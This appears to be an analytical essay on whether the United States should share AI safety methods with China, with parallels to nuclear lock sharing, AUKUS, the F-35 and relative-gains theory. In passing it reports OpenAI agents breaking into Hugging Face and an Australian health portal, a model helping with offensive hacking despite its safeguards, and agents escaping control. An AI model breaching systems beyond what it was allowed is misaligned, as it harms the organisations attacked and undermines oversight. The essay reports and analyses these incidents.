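### Chinese models that anyone can download

Chinese companies already share their models in the other direction, with almost no delay. Epoch lists Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, as open-weight models. When the laggard publishes a model, the leader gains little ability because it already has better ones, but it learns what the laggard's models can do. AISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help because the weights were public, and most of what outsiders know about the size of the gap comes from tests like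 that.

American users benefit too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models can also cost less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers pay the same low prices, and when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

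Xi has made this openness part of his diplomacy. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that in July he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build up their abilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump responded by claiming American leadership and rejecting any "globalist regulation". Xi is making his offers to countries that cannot build frontier models, so the offers may win China influence without much changing the balance of AI power with the United States.

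China also gives up little by releasing its models openly while they trail American ones, because it has no lead to lose. Some Chinese companies already restrict access to certain models. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through a service.

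## Can safety methods be shared while capabilities are withheld?

Publishing a model gives the laggard its abilities but few of its safeguards. A leader could instead share the methods that keep a model under control while withholding its best models, chips and training know-how. This would hardly narrow the gap, so it offers little to a laggard that fears permanent inferiority. The aim is to keep a disaster in the laggard's country from reaching the leader's. The United States once did something similar for its enemy's nuclear weapons.

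### Locks for Soviet warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until somebody enters the right code, so a thief, a rebellious officer or an unreliable ally cannot set it off as designed. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many warheads in Europe, some with allied forces. President Kennedy's June 1962 order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, required the locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

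Washington also wanted the Soviet Union to have the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In the best-known disclosure, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at a Michigan conference in December 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think this was possible because both sides plainly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked.

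Nuclear weapon locks became harder to share as they improved. Engineers could add an early lock to an existing weapon, but later ones sat deep inside the warhead and worked with its other parts, so explaining them would reveal some of the warhead's design. When China sought help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington refused. After September 2001, it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but withheld the locks. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the total risk. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their warheads.

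### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, explains this mixed record by the complexity of the technology. A simple safety method can be shared in a speech or a drawing, but a complex one depends on skills that people cannot fully write down. Engineers from both countries therefore have to work together for some time, and they have to know each other well enough to judge what they can discuss without giving away secrets. Without such ties between their scientists, two governments may be unable to make the transfer safely even if both want it.

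| Recipient | Safety technology | Ties between weapons scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple | Weak | United States shared it |
| Russia, from the mid-1990s | Complex | Strong | United States shared it |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Weaker | United States refused |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Complex | Weak | United States withheld the locks |

Russia is the only one of the four that received complex technology, so the theory depends heavily on that case. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories as the Soviet Union collapsed, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technology for the safety and security of warheads. But Russia was also no longer openly hostile and was short of money to guard thousands of warheads. That urgency could explain both the ties and the transfer. Four cases with the same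 donor are too few to tell whether the ties or the urgency mattered more.

RAND's commentary says that a lack of earlier engagement held back cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. It therefore suggests that American specialists meet Chinese AI experts now, even if only to restate points of agreement, so that they know whom to call if closer cooperation becomes necessary.

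### The laboratory exchanges with China

American and Chinese nuclear scientists were in contact well before the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, traces their contacts back to the 1970s. In July 1978 the laboratory received a 12-member Chinese delegation interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One of the visitors, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, had links to China's weapons program that few people knew about, even in China.

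Yang later arranged for Harold Agnew, who had just stepped down as director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew, the first Westerner to go there, walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and took home rock samples with Chinese permission. American scientists wanted to know what the ground was like because that helps in estimating the size of a distant explosion from its tremors. The friendly visit had produced useful intelligence, and a suspicious official could have said the same about Chinese visits to Los Alamos.

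In the mid-1990s the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began a formal exchange with their Chinese counterparts. They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to verify arms control, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated protective equipment in Beijing. The program collapsed the following year. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. Around the same time, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Lee spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped all but one of 59 charges, and the judge apologized to him.

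Specialists including Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who had helped revive scientific contact with China, disputed the committee's findings. Hecker also denies that China's weapons program succeeded mainly through theft. He points out that China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before any of these exchanges and after the Soviet Union had stopped helping. He credits cooperation with improving China's nuclear regulation and its protection of nuclear material, though he took part in much of this work and naturally thinks well of it. Still, the exchanges dealt with safety and verification, and an accusation of theft was enough to stop them. Theft, or the suspicion of it, can therefore end sharing that the victim wanted for its own protection.

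Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered security against nuclear and radiological terrorism, among other topics. The two governments opened a joint training center outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), the non-profit that started the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan. Experts without government mandates still met at the center in July 2026.

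### Which safety methods give little away

In AI, American and Chinese scientists are again closer to each other than their governments are. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has also been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

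Their paper describes the risks of rival governments working together on safety. Joint work might advance AI capabilities overall or help the rival catch up. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. A partner might also use its access to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers judge four kinds of work against these risks.

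| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification tools | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Test methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

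These ratings are the researchers' judgments and are not based on measurements. The order is still plausible, because it follows how much new information a partner would gain from each kind of work.

Protocols are written records of what both sides know. They could include an agreed definition of an AI incident and a list of what developers should report, to whom and how soon. RAND thinks the United States might learn from China here, since as of January 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting. Standards can still serve a national interest. Chinese companies have pushed through telecommunications standards that favor them, though Bucknall and colleagues call such abuse the exception.

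Another possible protocol would set standards for protecting model weights. Rivals could agree on how to guard a model and how an outsider could check the protection without seeing the weights, and each would then build its own defenses. Of the items on the list, this is the closest to a permissive action link, because it keeps a dangerous technology away from third parties without making it more powerful. It would also make the rival's models harder to steal, which an intelligence service might see as a drawback. If the leader explained its defenses in detail, it would reveal their weaknesses to a likely attacker.

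Verification tools can confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, without revealing anything else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory, observing aircraft carried only approved sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. Similar restrictions could limit what an inspector learns in a data center, although the inspector might still see its physical security measures. The greater worry is that one side could rig a tool to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Most of the tools are immature, and methods for proving that software meets a specification do not yet work for language models.

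Test methods carry more risk because a good test of a dangerous ability also helps someone who wants that ability. To measure dangerous abilities, testers look for techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and those techniques work for any user. Telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Developers trying to make a model better at hacking can also use a hacking test to measure their progress. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons knowledge are riskier still, since writing them takes expertise that governments keep secret. Rivals could more safely compare tests for bias or false statements, or work on general problems, such as models that score well because they saw the questions in training.

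Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software, which countries already exchange, to a joint computing center for safety research. A partner could use the center's chips for something else, or tamper with them.

### Training a model to behave

Alignment training, which tries to make a model follow its developer's intentions, is not one of the four areas, but both papers treat it as a difficult case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training steers the model toward the kinds they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. RAND adds that the raters can reward any values, including the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

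Research into how models work internally poses a similar problem. Its main purpose is to find evidence that a system is safe, but a few discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs help developers with few chips, so sharing the research would benefit the country from which Washington is withholding chips.

A leader can no longer withhold many of these methods. Human feedback, for example, is a published method that Chinese companies already use. The leader can still choose whether to share methods that nobody has published yet. RAND considers the argument that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of them anyway, and responds that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a method that mainly raises capability. But withholding one that mainly prevents a model from escaping control would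 leave Chinese models less safe than they could have been during those months, and the leader would share the consequences.

RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss procedures, such as risk management and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues would also share verification tools, which are highly technical. Their position seems better supported, because the danger depends on what a method reveals or enables, and a technical tool can be designed to reveal little. But verification tools are useful only once there is an agreement to verify.

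### Safer systems and bolder users

The Pakistani objection also applies to AI, because a model that behaves reliably is easier to put in charge of something important. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster and more dangerously. China might place a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in its armed forces, where a mistake could start a crisis. If the system worked well, China would be a stronger opponent.

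Sharing safety methods could cause more accidents if it leads the recipient to use its AI much more. Suppose, for illustration, that a military AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses and commanders use it 100 times a year. They can expect one dangerous failure every ten years. Foreign safety help then cuts the failure rate to one in 4,000. At the same level of use, they can expect one failure every 40 years. But if they now trust the system more and use it 1,000 times a year, they can expect one every four years. In this example, the help reduces accidents only if use grows less than fourfold.

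This reasoning assumes that fear of accidents is what limits use. A government that feels it is losing a race may deploy an unreliable system anyway, in which case safety help would mostly prevent failures. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's finding that a small safety improvement can tempt a cautious laggard to deploy likewise applies only to technology that the laggard would otherwise hold back. A leader would therefore do best to offer safety help for systems the rival already uses widely, such as chatbots and coding agents, and to be more careful about weapons, though it may know least about those.

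RAND concedes that better risk management could also embolden a user, but it prefers discussing such procedures because doing so reveals fewer technical secrets.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next large step came in late September 2026, when Xi visited Washington and agreed with Trump to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed both commitments. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

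The two governments did not quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and that its spokesman Guo Jiakun then referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

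Guo called the talks an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington does not want that, and Trump has rejected global AI rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent described a narrower agenda, saying the talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. Both countries would gain from progress on either problem, much as they gained from locks on warheads.

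In a speech on November 10, Bessent repeated his plan to share best practices for testing models and warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Comparing how long to test a model or who should approve its release would reveal little, but comparing tests for hacking ability would be among the riskier kinds of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Bessent did not say which kind of comparison he meant.

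Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a rule for the armed forces.

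The rule goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024 because it covers any major operation, but violations are hard to identify. Nobody has defined "major", and an officer who approves a machine's plan in five seconds still counts as involved. Each side would have to take the other's word for what happens in its command centers. Warhead locks did not require such trust, because each country fitted them for its own protection and had every reason to keep them working.

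Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or method, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described the trip as producing mostly agreements to keep talking. The promise is still notable because Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead. His treasury secretary, Bessent, still has that concern, and said on the day of Trump's announcement that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

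### What an incident alert would have to contain

The incident channel is the most concrete item on the agenda and reveals the least technology. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not set a start date for the channel or explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo points out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it learns of them and can warn the other. The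 two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for using the channel and probably employ technical staff to run it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

If the threshold for alerts were actual harm, alerts would be rare and easy to justify, but companies would not report the harmless escapes from which the other side could learn most. A lower threshold would make companies reveal more than they want to. If they warned that an unreleased model had escaped, the rival would learn that the model exists and something about what it can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense times, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

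The recipient of an alert may also not believe it. In a crisis, a government would mainly use an alert to say that a runaway agent had attacked a power grid and that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim may be unable to tell them apart in the first hours. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion, or if it included technical details that helped the victim stop the agent. Those details might reveal how the agent works, so the sender's security officials would probably object to releasing them.

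## What does technology sharing among allies show?

Security officials object to revealing secrets to allies as well as to rivals. The United States has given its allies nuclear weapon designs, submarine reactors and stealth aircraft, but often late, on strict terms and without the most sensitive parts.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work, and each promised not to pass it to other countries without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of these promises when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The act made no exception for Britain, and it barred exchanges with other countries even about industrial uses of atomic energy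 until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed.

In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb alone, and it tested one in October 1952. Between those dates Britain and the United States discussed renewing their cooperation, but the talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 for spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British team, so American officials could argue that secrets shared with Britain would reach Moscow.

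Two events in late 1957 changed Washington's position. In October, Sputnik made Soviet technology look more advanced than Americans had assumed. In November, Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb. In July 1958, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The responsible congressional committee explained that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and that theoretical knowledge or a few tests would not be enough. Only Britain qualified. This is partly why Kissinger later resorted to hints with France, which first tested a bomb in 1960.

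The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defense Agreement in July 1958. Under it, each government decides for itself whether a disclosure serves its security. The recipient has to protect what it receives and may not pass it to another country without permission. The United States may send Britain non-nuclear parts of warheads, but not a finished warhead. Britain soon had the details of an American hydrogen bomb and produced its own version.

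Twelve years of American refusal had not prevented a British bomb, although they probably delayed it and made it more expensive. By 1958 Washington was giving up little by sharing, and both allies could stop paying for the same research twice. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says that the arrangement has let Britain cut its costs significantly while keeping a deterrent it can operate independently. For decades, the agreement allowed some transfers of nuclear material and equipment only until a fixed date, which the two governments extended about every ten years. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts, reports that they dropped the end date in 2024. Washington therefore no longer has a regular occasion to reconsider the transfers.

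Relying on an ally has also caused problems for Britain. In 1960 it canceled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy an American one called Skybolt. The United States canceled Skybolt in 1962 after failed tests and rising costs. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then had to persuade President Kennedy to sell him Polaris missiles instead.

### Australia's sealed reactors

Under AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Australia could not build the nuclear engines alone, so it would have failed the test that Congress set in 1958. The submarines' fuel is highly enriched uranium, which a state could in principle use in a bomb.

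The AUKUS partners plan to limit Australia's access to the nuclear fuel by sealing it in. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AUKUS new agreement signed to enable transfer of nuclear materials* says that Australia will receive the nuclear material in "complete, welded power units". According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Agreement strengthens AUKUS submarine partnership* (2024), the units in the submarines built in Australia will never need refueling. Australia therefore has no reason to open one or to enrich uranium. The partners say that removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine. Australian crews and engineers will still learn a lot, because the agreement lets the three countries exchange information about naval reactors.

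Australia carries most of the liability. It must store and dispose of the spent fuel and cover its partners against claims over nuclear accidents, SpaceWar reports. The United States, like the other partners, can leave the agreement with a year's notice. Before transferring a submarine, the president must also certify to Congress that doing so will not weaken the American undersea fleet. The Pentagon spent much of 2025 reviewing the deal, although Trump endorsed it that October.

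Besides the sealed reactors, the AUKUS partners want to develop other military technology together, but American companies normally need a license to send such technology even to an ally. In September 2024 the State Department began exempting much of this trade from licensing when it takes place between approved companies in the three countries. Britain and Australia first had to show that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Australia passed a law that made it a crime to give controlled military technology to most foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The State Department still declined to certify the two countries in April 2024, and certified them only in August. It also kept the license requirement for a list of sensitive technologies.

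### The F-35 without its source code

Several allies helped pay for the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Britain contributed about $2 billion as the only top-tier partner. Its ministers wanted the source code, the human-readable version of the aircraft's software, because a country that has it can add weapons or change how the aircraft recognizes threats without asking the manufacturer. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the program over access to technology, but stayed after Washington assured the British that they could operate the aircraft independently. Three years later, an American program official said that no partner would get the source code, and that the United States would update the software itself and send out the new versions.

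Buyers have some freedom within this arrangement. Britain, Australia and Canada run a joint laboratory in Florida that prepares the data their aircraft use to identify enemy radars and missiles. Israel won permission to install some of its own electronic systems. But Washington expelled Turkey from the program in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system. Turkey had not given Russia any of the aircraft's technology, but Washington feared that if Turkey operated the two systems side by side, Russia could use the air defense system to learn how to detect the F-35.

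In March 2025, after some European politicians worried that Washington could disable their aircraft remotely, the F-35 program office denied that the jet had a kill switch. An F-35 would keep flying for a while without American support, but its threat data would become outdated and its operator would eventually run out of spare parts.

### What the owner demanded each time

| Condition | British warheads | Australian submarines | F-35 |
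|---|---|---|---|
| Shared enemy | Soviet Union | China, though the partners avoid naming it | Russia or China for most buyers |
| Security rules | Agreed protection for classified information | Export laws that Washington judges comparable | No exposure to Russian air defenses |
| Part the United States keeps back | Finished warheads | The inside of the reactor | Source code |
| Passing it on | Only with consent | Only with consent | Only with consent |
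| Could the recipient build it alone? | Largely | No | Britain could build much of it |

Britain received nuclear weapon designs in 1958 because it could already make similar weapons. Australia, which cannot build a naval reactor, is getting a sealed one. The recipient's ability therefore seems to affect the form sharing takes more than whether it happens. The F-35 does not fit this pattern well, since Britain had a strong aircraft industry and still did not get the source code. One likely reason is commercial. A partner that could modify the aircraft freely would need less from the American manufacturer and could compete with it for upgrades.

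### American chips and models for friendly countries

Chips are the main AI technology that Washington lets friendly countries buy. President Biden's last chip rule, issued in January 2025, let 18 close allies and partners buy without limits but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, and began negotiating with countries individually. That month Trump announced a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department did not approve sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain until November. Each could buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, if it met security and reporting requirements. American officials had earlier pressed G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, and G42 said it had done so.

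The November 2026 rule made the security terms stricter. CyberScoop reports that exporters and data centers must now check whether anybody in an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales to five other countries now need licenses because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up elsewhere. One of the five, Thailand, is a U.S. treaty ally. Companies with sales under way in the five countries have 90 days to get licenses.

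Washington also promotes exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes the customers as allies and "trusted foreign buyers" and offers the companies priority in license reviews and access to federal credit. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, foreign companies may join unless they are in China or under Chinese control, and officials judge each package partly on its cybersecurity and how the buyer will use it. A proposal is stronger if it could win over a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology.

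The program thus aims to keep allies as customers, not to make them AI powers. A buyer gets working systems and perhaps a large data center, but the terms don't give it the know-how to train a frontier model. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, because it now risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway. In August 2026 the State Department started another program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

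### Britain loses and regains early access

Britain has unusual access to American models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Its tests of Claude Mythos in April 2026 made other governments want to learn from its methods, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government spokesperson says in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

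Anthropic, however, did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organizations. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is coherent, because a model that finds security flaws is useful first to whoever repairs them. The policy also made a close ally wait until after the United States for access.

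On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The change followed weeks of British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

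Ordinary British users are in a weaker position than the testers. A white paper presented in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns against taking foreign models for granted in critical infrastructure, now that Washington has shown it can withdraw them through its June order, which also cut off allied users. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But AISI's testers still need an American company's cooperation to examine an unreleased American model.

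### Which conditions could hold with China

China meets one of these conditions better than most allies do. Its companies build models that trail the American ones by months, while Britain has no major AI developer. By the 1958 standard, China would qualify for American help and Britain would not. But in 1958 Washington also wanted a stronger Britain, because British bombs added to the forces facing the Soviet Union. It does not want a stronger China, and a capable recipient is the most likely to use what it learns to take the lead.

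The two countries have no common enemy either. They face common dangers, which give them a reason to share safety methods but give neither a reason to want the other to have better models.

Rules that protect the technology from outsiders, such as agreed standards for guarding model weights, could hold. Beijing is much less likely to keep a rule against military use when its own armed forces want the technology. Washington could punish Turkey by expelling it from a program it valued, but once China had a copy of a model, the only comparable penalty would be to stop future deliveries.

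Sealing parts reduces how much the owner must trust the recipient, but it would probably protect an AI model shared with a rival less well than it protects the Australian reactors. The model would stay inside hardware designed so that the laggard could use it but not open it. Australia has strong reasons not to cut open a reactor, including its alliance and its fleet. China would have skilled engineers, years to work on the hardware and little friendship to lose. Suspicion would also be a problem. European governments worried about a kill switch in an ally's aircraft, and Chinese generals would be far more wary of what a sealed American system might do. Sealing might work for a civilian system that each side could do without.

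Inspection has a similar problem. A third country could test both sides' models and report the results without handing over any weights, and Britain would like to do this. But China would have little reason to rely on a British tester that the White House can shut out with a request.

Restrictions on passing on shared technology would require a large change in Chinese practice, because many Chinese companies publish their model weights. Beijing would have to stop them from publishing any model that contained shared American work. American officials would find violations as hard to prove as distillation.

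## Why do states refuse to share even when both would gain?

Even if American officials could verify how China used a shared model, they might still refuse to share one because China could gain more from it than the United States would. Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, or how much better off a deal leaves a state, from relative gains, or how much the state gains compared with its partner. A state that cares enough about relative gains will turn down a deal that benefits both sides if its partner would gain more.

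### Who will gain more?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of this problem in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them from each other, so an insecure state offered a mutual gain has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz concluded that states will not cooperate, even when both would gain a lot, while each fears how the other would use its gains.

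Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this argument against scholars who believed that repeated dealings and international institutions could often bring self-interested states to cooperate. He thought that states do not insist on gaining the most, but that their main aim in any relationship is to stop others from gaining ground on them. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, in a formula:

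U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference.

Suppose that sharing an AI model gives the leader 10 and the laggard 15. The leader then values the deal at U = 10 − 5k, where k is the weight a state puts on the difference between the two gains. A leader with a k of 0 cares only about its own gain and values the deal at 10. At a k of 2 it is indifferent, and above 2 it refuses, although the deal would have left it 10 better off. The laggard values the deal at 15 + 5k, so the more it cares about relative gains, the more it likes the deal. In general, a leader that would gain V while the laggard gained a larger amount W refuses when k is greater than V/(W − V). If the laggard gained 20 instead of 15, the leader would refuse above a k of 1, and if the laggard gained 110, above 0.1.

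Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is less strict than his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if it believes its partners will gain more. Under the formula, a state with a k of 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 still values the deal at 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula, but the prose may be at fault, since governments do sign unequal deals. Nobody has measured k for any government, so the numbers here are useful only for comparing one deal with another.

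### What a third state changes

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that the effect weakens when more states compete. It weakens because both partners in a deal gain on the states they leave out, as Grieco's formula can illustrate if the leader compares its gain with the average gain of all other states and states outside the deal gain nothing. With two states, that average is the laggard's gain of 15. Adding a third state lowers it to 7.5, which is less than the leader's gain of 10, so the leader would sign however large its k was.

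The leader need not treat every other state as equally important. If it gives the laggard's gain a weight of w and the remaining weight to outsiders that gain nothing, it compares its own gain of 10 with 15w.

| Weight on the laggard | The leader refuses if k is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 5 |
| Two-thirds or less | It never refuses |

Washington probably judges its position in frontier AI almost entirely against China's. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes a world with more centers of power. It mentions Saudi Arabia's ambition to become the third-largest AI market, French and Israeli plans to lead in specialized applications, and India's supply of engineers. These countries could give the United States and China more partners and customers. But none of them could soon use a frontier model to threaten the United States,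 so they would hardly change the comparison that worries American officials.

Snidal's argument also depends on outsiders gaining nothing. According to a research project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, his conclusion fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they joined the deal. A leaked AI model is close to a public good. If the shared model reached every country and each gained 15, the average would be 15 again, and the leader would refuse whenever k exceeded 2, regardless of the number of states.

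Lieshout notes that a small group makes it easier to see when a member breaks a bargain. This helps the United States and China, which each have only one government to watch, although Snidal's result suggests that they also have the most reason to resent each other's gains.

The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. If each is right about his own case, the question is which case better fits the world, and frontier AI in 2026 looks more like Grieco's.

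### When force is a live option

Robert Powell, the third participant, questioned whether states have a fixed taste for relative gains. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students that summarizes his work, a state's concern about its partner's gains results from its security environment, so scholars who simply assume the concern treat an effect as a cause. A state minds its partner's gain when the partner could benefit from using that gain to attack it.

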